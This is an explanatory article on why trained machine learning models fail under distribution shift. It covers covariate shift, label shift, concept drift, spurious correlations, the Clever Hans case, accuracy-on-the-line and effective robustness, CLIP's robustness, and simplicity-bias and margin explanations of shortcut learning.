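# Why trained models fail outside their training conditions, and how to check what they rely on

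## What changes between training and use, and what a sanity check is

A machine learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples. Developers collect pairs, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the recorded ones. In a large neural network, developers can't simply read this rule from the trained model, so they judge the model by its score on examples they kept out of training. A model can score very well on that test and then do badly in use, for example in another hospital, two years later, or with a cheaper camera. Any difference between the data in training and the data in use is called distribution shift.

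### One source for training and testing

Most training follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over the training examples. For a model f and n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), that average is (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Developers actually want a low average loss over the whole population the examples come from. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning explains, they can rarely obtain data for that whole population, so they minimise the average over the sample instead.

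To check the stand-in, developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this test assumes both parts come from the same distribution, which holds if the same mechanisms generated and sampled both parts. The score on such a test is in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the score on data from a different source, period or setting, and a random split does not estimate it.

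The split between training and test data can even hide the problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test parts held similar mixes of writers. Data doesn't come shuffled this way in nature, and the shuffling removed the evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

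### Three ways for the data to change

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each correct answer occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each pair of input and answer occurs. This definition is so wide that it includes changes no method could detect from the inputs alone, such as swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" while all the pictures stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes from this example that robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how the data may change. The usual assumptions hold one part of the joint distribution fixed.

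*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses one example to cover all the standard cases. A reader of online property news is looking for a flat, so a filter keeps articles on ordinary housing and drops those on holiday homes.

Suppose a new editor changes the news site's writing style, but the same articles still matter to the reader. This is covariate shift, where P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. It also occurs when a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bikes is given paintings of them, because a painted chair should still be labeled "chair".

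Suppose instead that a crisis brings more articles on housing and fewer on holiday homes, all written as before. This is label shift, where P(y) changes but P(x|y), the kind of input that goes with each answer, stays the same. Flu is a familiar example from medicine. Because diseases cause symptoms, a flu wave raises the number of patients with flu without changing the symptoms of flu. But it can greatly change the probability that a patient with given symptoms has flu. If 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever, then when 5% of patients have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 30% have flu, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A model fitted in summer would therefore miss many cases in winter.

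Finally, the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so articles on holiday homes become the relevant ones. This is concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes because the correct answer to the same input has changed, not merely because some answers have become more common. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness drift in this way. Gama and colleagues call this "real" concept drift and use "concept drift" alone for any change in the joint distribution, while Dive into Deep Learning uses the term "concept shift". Concept drift is hard to detect here because the stream of articles may look the same as before, and only the reader's reactions reveal the change.

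### One-off shift, continuing change and noise

When a change happens is mostly separate from which part of the distribution changes, as the University of Pennsylvania lecture notes in *distribution shift* point out. A model that moves from one hospital to another goes through a single shift, and then its new data source is stable. Under non-stationarity, the source keeps changing. Gama and colleagues distinguish changes that are sudden (a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently), incremental (a sensor slowly wears out), gradual (a reader goes back and forth between old and new interests for a while), and recurring (an old fashion returns). Sometimes the model causes the change, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. In all these settings, a model that nobody updates tends to lose accuracy.

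Noise is a disturbance in inputs or labels that carries no information about the correct answer, such as a single faulty sensor reading or a mistyped label. The source of the data has not changed, so there is nothing to adapt to, and retraining after every glitch would make a system worse. Noise can be hard to separate from shift, though. Each speck on a traffic camera's lens is noise, but the steady loss of sharpness as the lens degrades over the years is a shift, because it changes P(x).

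### Artefacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

An artefact is a feature that comes from how the data or environment was made and isn't part of the task. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. The company could easily get blood from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students for the healthy samples. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease. Simulation also produces artefacts. A company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine, and the detector did very well on test images from the same engine. But it had learned to recognise the single texture that the engine used for every roadside, so it was useless in a real car.

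A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in training but need not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if nobody should expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it as any correlation between the answer and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task. Under this definition, some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and water, and others come from sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Artefacts are of the second kind. The paper accepts the awkward consequence that if the user wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Statistics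 of the data therefore cannot determine which feature is spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that chance can also produce such links, since random variation in a small sample may look like a pattern.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation instead of what the task is about. A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules work on these images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on similar test images, so testing on those can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to random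 guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. They also report a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave fairly good predictions, but the detector did poorly at new hospitals.

Research on this problem is scattered under several labels, including *shortcut learning*, *simplicity bias* and *Clever Hans*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) brings together these and other labels to compare remedies that were developed separately.

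### Clever Hans

The last of those labels comes from a horse named Hans. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, describes how he found out what the horse was doing. Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin as a horse that could calculate, read and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which convinced many sceptics, but the strangers knew the answers to their own questions, just as von Osten did, so the test had left that condition unchanged.

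Pfungst removed that one condition. In tests between 13 October and 29 November 1904, he and his colleagues showed Hans number cards, sometimes with the questioner knowing the number and sometimes with nobody present knowing it. They alternated the two procedures so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, he was right in 29 of 31 trials under the first procedure and 3 of 31 under the second.

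Hans was responding to a cue from the questioner. Pfungst put large blinders on him and found that he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the cue. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward very slightly after asking the question, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right number. Neither von Osten nor the spectators had noticed these movements. Finally, Pfungst produced the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

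Machine learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans" for models that give correct answers based on the wrong features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) stresses that standard validation does not detect this effect. The study found it to be widespread in models that flag unusual items and traced it mostly to the structure of those models and less to accidents in the data, so a clean dataset does not guarantee that a model uses the right features.

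### Background against shape

An example with numbers shows why ordinary testing misses a shortcut. In the cows and camels example from Arjovsky and colleagues, most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures. A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of these pictures. A rule that uses only the animal's shape is right 90% of the time on any background, since some animals are half hidden or badly lit.

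| Pictures where background and animal agree | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training and held-out test) | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

A procedure that minimises average error must choose the background rule, because it makes half as many mistakes, and that rule will also do better on a held-out test from the same source. Allowing the model to combine the two cues does not help. If their errors are independent, the background is more likely to be right whenever the cues conflict in training (its odds of being right are 19 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the other cue), so the most accurate combined rule always follows the background. This example does not explain why real networks rely on shortcuts even when a better feature is available, which is a harder question.

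The example also shows that the same change can be classed as different types of shift, depending on which inputs are considered. If the whole picture determines the right answer, a change in backgrounds is covariate shift, because the correct label for a cow on sand is "cow" both before and after the change. For a model that uses only the background, the change has the effect of concept drift, because the probability of "cow" given grass has dropped from 95% to 50%.

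Real networks fall between the two rules. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in training appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard image network's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, a figure known as worst-group accuracy. A pure background rule would have scored zero there, so the network had learned something about birds. After a single pass through the training data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Average accuracy therefore differed by only 3.5 points between a network that partly recognised birds and one that mostly recognised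 scenery.

### Checking the model and checking the tool

A sanity check is a test with a known right outcome that a model or diagnostic tool should pass before anyone relies on it. For a model, the check tests whether it uses an artefact. If the cows are shown on sand and the camels on grass, a model that goes by shape keeps its 90% accuracy, while the accuracy of one that goes by background falls sharply. Pfungst's cards were a check of this kind, because a horse that could really read would have answered them correctly.

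A diagnostic tool should accurately show what the model does. One common tool is the attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its estimated contribution to the output. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) tests such tools on finding Clever Hans cases, and describes a classifier that recognised "horse" by a watermark on the photograph. Checking the tool itself requires models whose rule is already known, such as one classifier built to use only background and another built to use only shape. If both label the same picture of a cow on grass "cow", the tool should mark the grass for the first classifier and the animal for the second. If the two maps look alike, the tool has failed, even if the maps seem sensible.

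Checking a model is easily confused with checking the tool used to inspect it. A map that marks the grass suggests a flaw in the model, but if the model really does use the grass, the map is also evidence that the tool works. A faulty tool can make a bad model look sound, as happened with Hans. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether the horse had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made more than half of the "unseen" answers correct, as if the horse did not need to see anyone. Pfungst got a clear result only with blinders 15 centimetres square.

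Researchers disagree about the main problem and how to address it. Some expect the gap between training and use to close as models improve and their training data cover more of the world. Others think that ordinary training inherently favours shortcuts, because it reinforces any feature that lowers the average error. Those who work with changing data hold that a fixed model goes out of date whatever features it uses, so models must keep adapting. Others argue that accuracy cannot show which features a model relies on, so researchers must examine its explanations or internal workings. Some prefer to change the inputs and observe what happens to the output, as Pfungst did.

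## The case that better models and broader data close the gap

On the most optimistic of these views, accuracy drops outside the training conditions, but developers can predict the size of the drop from the ordinary test score, and better models lose less. Proponents would close the remaining gap by training on data that cover more of the world, so that fewer situations are new to the model. They accept that models use shortcuts but expect shortcuts to matter less as accuracy rises and training data broaden.

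The cow and camel example fits this account. The background rule had a lower average error than the shape rule only because background and animal agreed in 95% of the training pictures. If developers added enough pictures of cows on beaches and camels in meadows to bring that agreement below 90%, the shape rule would have the lower average error, and ordinary training would favour it.

### A nearly straight line

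The evidence began with re-creations of well-known test sets. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers repeated its collection procedure to make a new test set, ImageNet-V2. Most ImageNet models scored about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both. But the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and their new scores rose steadily with their old ones.

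Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained many models on one source of data, then plotted each model's accuracy on data from a changed source against its accuracy on held-out data from the original source. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. In most cases the points lay close to a straight line. R² measures how close, and equals 1 when every point is on the line.

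| Training data | Changed test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of the same kind | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
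| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

The last row is a much looser fit than the others. On CIFAR-10, though, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line and not off it, even when the researchers kept only 1% of the examples. Earlier theory had not predicted this. It only limited how much the two accuracies could differ, based on how different the two data sources were, so two models with equal test scores could still have performed very differently on the other source.

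### The probit scale

The line is straight only on a probit scale, which stretches the differences between high accuracies. The probit of an accuracy is the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% maps to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% therefore covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 84%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain.

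Suppose the probit of a model's accuracy on the changed data is always 0.7 times the probit of its accuracy on ordinary data. A model with 84% ordinary accuracy then gets 76% on the changed data, one with 97.7% gets 92%, and one with 99.87% gets about 98%. Better models close the gap in the sense that it shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6 and then to 2. But the ratio of the error rate on changed data to the error rate on ordinary data grows, from 1.5 for the first model to 3.5 for the second and about 13 for the third.

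Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. If a linear classifier's boundary passes midway between the clouds, the probit of its accuracy is the distance from the boundary to a centre, divided by σ. If the data then change, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so Δ has little effect. Every classifier's probit is therefore multiplied by roughly α/γ, with a deviation that shrinks like 1/√d.

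This result depends on Δ being unrelated to the trained models. Miller and colleagues note that the linear trend can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A change that reverses a shortcut has a similar effect without an adversary. Putting cows on sand, for example, changes the same feature the models learned to use in training.

### Where the line fails

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must detect tumours. The images that test models under changed conditions come from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread.

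Random pixel noise also broke the pattern. When the researchers added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, as their theory had suggested. The third exception was a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test data. An average over a whole test set may also hide groups of cases in which the trend reverses. Miller and colleagues say researchers should not work only on ordinary accuracy.

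### Effective robustness

If the two accuracies rise together, a better score on changed data may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a quantity called effective robustness. It is the model's height above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed data, and β(acc₁) is the value of acc₂ that the line for standard models predicts.

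We can compare two invented models using the same line with slope 0.7. Model A scores 97.7% on the ordinary test and 91.9% on the changed data, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 84.1% on the ordinary test and 82% on the changed data, where the line predicts 75.8%, so its effective robustness is 6.2 points. B's accuracy drops much less when the data change, but A is more accurate on both tests and is still the better choice for most users.

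A model can even move up relative to the line by getting worse. If A has to choose between two classes and guesses at random on half of its inputs, its scores fall to 73.9% and 71%, but it is now 3.7 points above the line. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also require a useful technique to raise accuracy on the changed data.

A 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds what its accuracy on the standard test set predicts. Most techniques designed for robustness, including training with added noise, gave no effective robustness on natural changes in the data. Only larger and more varied training sets helped with several kinds of change, but the gains were small. The accurate models that stood out were 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points above their predicted accuracy, and one network trained on 300 million images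 was slightly below its prediction.

### Why CLIP stood above the line

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, showed a much larger effect. It has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture's numbers became closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lion", and takes the closest match. CLIP's accuracy was about 6 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, half the usual drop.

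CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the kind of data, the captions in training, the wording of the class captions, and the training objective. Earlier experiments had ruled out amount alone, since training on a random part of the same data only moves a model along the line relating accuracy on the standard test to accuracy on shifted data.

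To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these pairs had no more effective robustness than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs. In the reverse test, they trained an image network without any text on about 15 million Flickr pictures, a more varied set than ImageNet, then labelled some of the pictures by searching their captions for class names. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the changed test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. The wording of the captions and the training objective also made little difference, which left the variety of the pictures as the main cause of the robustness.

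*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a wider set of models. Sixteen CLIP image networks trained on broad data were robust and kept part of that robustness after further training on ImageNet. The versions trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs were not robust.

A more direct test varies the mix of training images and holds everything else fixed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost only on natural photographs had an accuracy of 19.5%. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so variety closed less than half of the gap. On Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings,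 the models failed to generalise even with the added variety.

Broader training data does not always improve accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches in training. They suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut from the added data, namely that a sketch always shows one of the classes that had sketches in training. When the added sketches instead showed classes that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

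### The pruning experiment

CLIP may have scored well because the web contains many sketches, and its training data included pictures very like the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence for this. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those without a close match.

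They then removed the advantage and retrained. They started with about 200 million LAION pictures, with duplicates already removed, plus ImageNet's training pictures, and used an existing CLIP model to score how similar any two pictures were. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

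| CLIP's training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| LAION plus ImageNet, about 201 million pictures | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| The same without 8.3 million pictures closest to the test sketches | 68.3% | 44.8% |

Close matches accounted for 5.4 points of the sketch score. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, so a lead of about 30 points remained. When the researchers pruned for six test sets at once, removing 12.4 million pictures, the sketch score was still 44.1%.

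This rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and when CLIP was later retrained on natural photographs alone, it lost most of its advantage.

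### What counts as outside

A stronger objection is that CLIP's height above the line depends on using ImageNet, which CLIP did not train on, as the ordinary test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet models with models trained on Flickr pictures. The Flickr models looked more robust when measured against ImageNet accuracy, but the order reversed when both were measured against accuracy on Flickr pictures.

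They therefore predicted accuracy on changed data from both ordinary scores, fitting a plane instead of a line. Average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for models trained on LAION pictures, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the Flickr models. On this measure, CLIP has no special resilience to change. It does as well on sketches as its accuracy on its own, broader data predicts.

Supporters of broader data can accept this result, because they recommend making unfamiliar conditions familiar. But it weakens any hope that a broadly trained model will also cope with conditions missing from its data. The method of Shi and colleagues requires knowing what each model was trained on, so outsiders cannot apply it to models with private training data.

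Variety in the training data isn't always what helps, either. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, trained networks first on various picture sets and then on the wildlife photographs. The number of pictures in the first stage mattered most, and more variety within each class had no effect. Pictures of inanimate objects helped as much as pictures of animals. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that both scale and a wider range of concepts helped CLIP cope with very uneven class frequencies, which is a different problem from a change of source.

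### Current vision-language models

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) still treats it as known that language models with better scores on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data, and subtracts this effect before comparing test sets. But broad training has not eliminated the gap. Vision-language models answer free-form questions about pictures, and according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), those that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which distorted images also lower performance.

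*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) presents the strongest recent challenge. It tested 18 open vision-language models by asking whether an object was present in a picture. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The models' ranking by error on the random questions barely predicted their ranking by false "yes" answers about suggested objects (correlation −0.15). These models don't share a training set, so the result doesn't directly contradict the original line, which Miller and colleagues proposed for models that do. But people who choose among finished models are usually comparing models with different training sets.

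Mohammad and Younis then erased objects from pictures, leaving their surroundings, to measure how much each model relied on the scene. They used this measurement and an estimate of how often scenes would mislead to choose a model for new pictures. On two picture collections where most questions were misleading, the chosen model's error was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. The method did not bring such an improvement on a third collection, COCO, although they had predicted it would.

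## The case that ordinary training favours shortcuts

Broader data help when they include the conditions in which a model will be used. But Geirhos, Arjovsky, Sagawa and other researchers doubt that collecting more data is enough, because ordinary training reinforces whatever lowers the average error, and more data of the same kind contain the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger rarely removes the opportunities for shortcuts, since large and varied datasets still have systematic biases.

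On this view, data alone seldom determine which rule a model learns. The rule also depends on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions that come from the architecture, the choice of examples, the loss function and the optimisation method. For instance, the network that told stars from moons by their position was fully connected. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over the picture.

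### When the shortcut lowers the error

Sometimes the most accurate model for the training data has to use the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn these marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not show. The marks therefore gave the network extra information, but they would be missing when it was used to help make a diagnosis.

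Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind, in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear rule for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. With σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. X₂ gets most of the weight because it is a close copy of Y, and more examples would only make the estimates of these weights more precise. If an intervention then sets X₂ to, say, a million, the predictions become absurd. The rule "predict X₁" would still work, but ordinary training does not choose it because, with σ² = 10, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both variables.

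### Simplicity bias

In many other tasks the shortcut adds no information. Hair colour alone determines whether the label "blond" is right, so a model could avoid all errors without using gender, yet trained networks do use it. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had used this bias to explain why networks do well on new data, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

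"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs one, because all positive examples lie on one side. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. To find out which features a trained network used, the paper shuffles the values of some features among the examples and leaves the others unchanged.

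In one experiment, the data had one linear feature and up to 249 slab features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect. The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

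Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that allowed 100%. Small networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples. Training therefore failed even at what it is designed to do, which is to keep average error low on familiar data. Trying many learning rates and other settings did not help.

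Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of the task. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). But the experiments used purpose-built data, and it is only a hypothesis that real shortcuts such as backgrounds are the simple features. The bias can also do harm where there is no obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model may do worse on one group of cases just because that group is more complex for it, even if the training data are balanced.

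### The preference for large margins

A shortcut can also win against a reliable feature that is equally simple. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task to show this. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input of 300 numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The shortcut, z, equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the others. The stable feature is y itself. B is 10, so the shortcut's values are ten times as large as the stable feature's. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get f(x), and predicts the sign of the sum. A weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0 on everything else solves the task perfectly under any conditions.

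The researchers trained such a model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where z equalled y only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it had 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, which is worse than guessing. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had reached another perfect solution to the training data rather than getting stuck.

The margin, y·f(x), is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident. The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins after every answer is right. Earlier work had shown that, in a linear model, the weights then approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

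Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1 for the same margin, so the sum is 0.01, but the examples where the shortcut is wrong have a margin of −1. The model can correct these exceptions by memorising their noise. For each exception i, it adds γ·yᵢ·δᵢ to the weights on the noise, where γ is a small number. With d noise features, this raises that example's own margin by about γd, because the added weights line up with its noise. In any other example, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the effect grows only like γ√d. When d is large, the model can therefore memorise the exceptions with small weights and little effect on the other examples.

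Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, including 10 exceptions, and 10,000 noise features. A shortcut weight of 0.14 gives a margin of 1.4 on most examples and −1.4 on the exceptions. Noise weights whose squares sum to about 0.007 can add 2.7 to the exceptions' margins, and they typically shift the other margins by less than 0.1. All the margins should then be above 1. The squares of the shortcut and noise weights sum to about 0.03, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

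New examples have new noise, so the memorised weights are useless and the model's answer depends mostly on the shortcut. In the experiment, the model was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where it failed. With the shortcut failing in nine cases out of ten, overall accuracy was about 36%.

Puli and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, the max-margin solution very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. The shortcut must fail in fewer than a tenth of the training examples, B must be large enough, and d must be at least a constant times k·log(3n), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number in which the shortcut fails. The model does not need more weights than examples.

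If n grows while the number of features and the share of exceptions stay the same, there are eventually too many exceptions to meet the condition on d, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem therefore explains why a model may rely on the shortcut at a given dataset size, but it does not show that more data of the same kind can never help.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. A model that uses a shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. If the linear task has more examples than features, only the stable feature can give every example the same margin. One of their four loss functions penalises very large outputs by adding λ·f(x)² to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. All four improved worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and one dataset of online comments, which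 suggests that margins matter outside the linear task too.

The two explanations are in tension. Shah and colleagues found that networks rely on the simple feature even when this leaves them with a very small margin, and they consider linear models too limited to explain the failures of real networks. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. The results are compatible because Shah and colleagues trained non-linear networks on features of unequal complexity, while Puli and colleagues proved their theorem for linear models with equally simple features. Neither study shows which mechanism matters more in a large network trained on ordinary photographs.

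### What a shortcut costs in use

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formula for the cost of relying on a spurious feature. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. Let h be the model's prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the average prediction for a given core part when the spurious part varies as it does in use. Then

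E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

where E is the average over the data in use. The left side is the model's error in use. On the right are the error with the spurious feature averaged out and the variation in the predictions that this feature causes. Since that variation is never negative, reliance on the feature can only add to the error.

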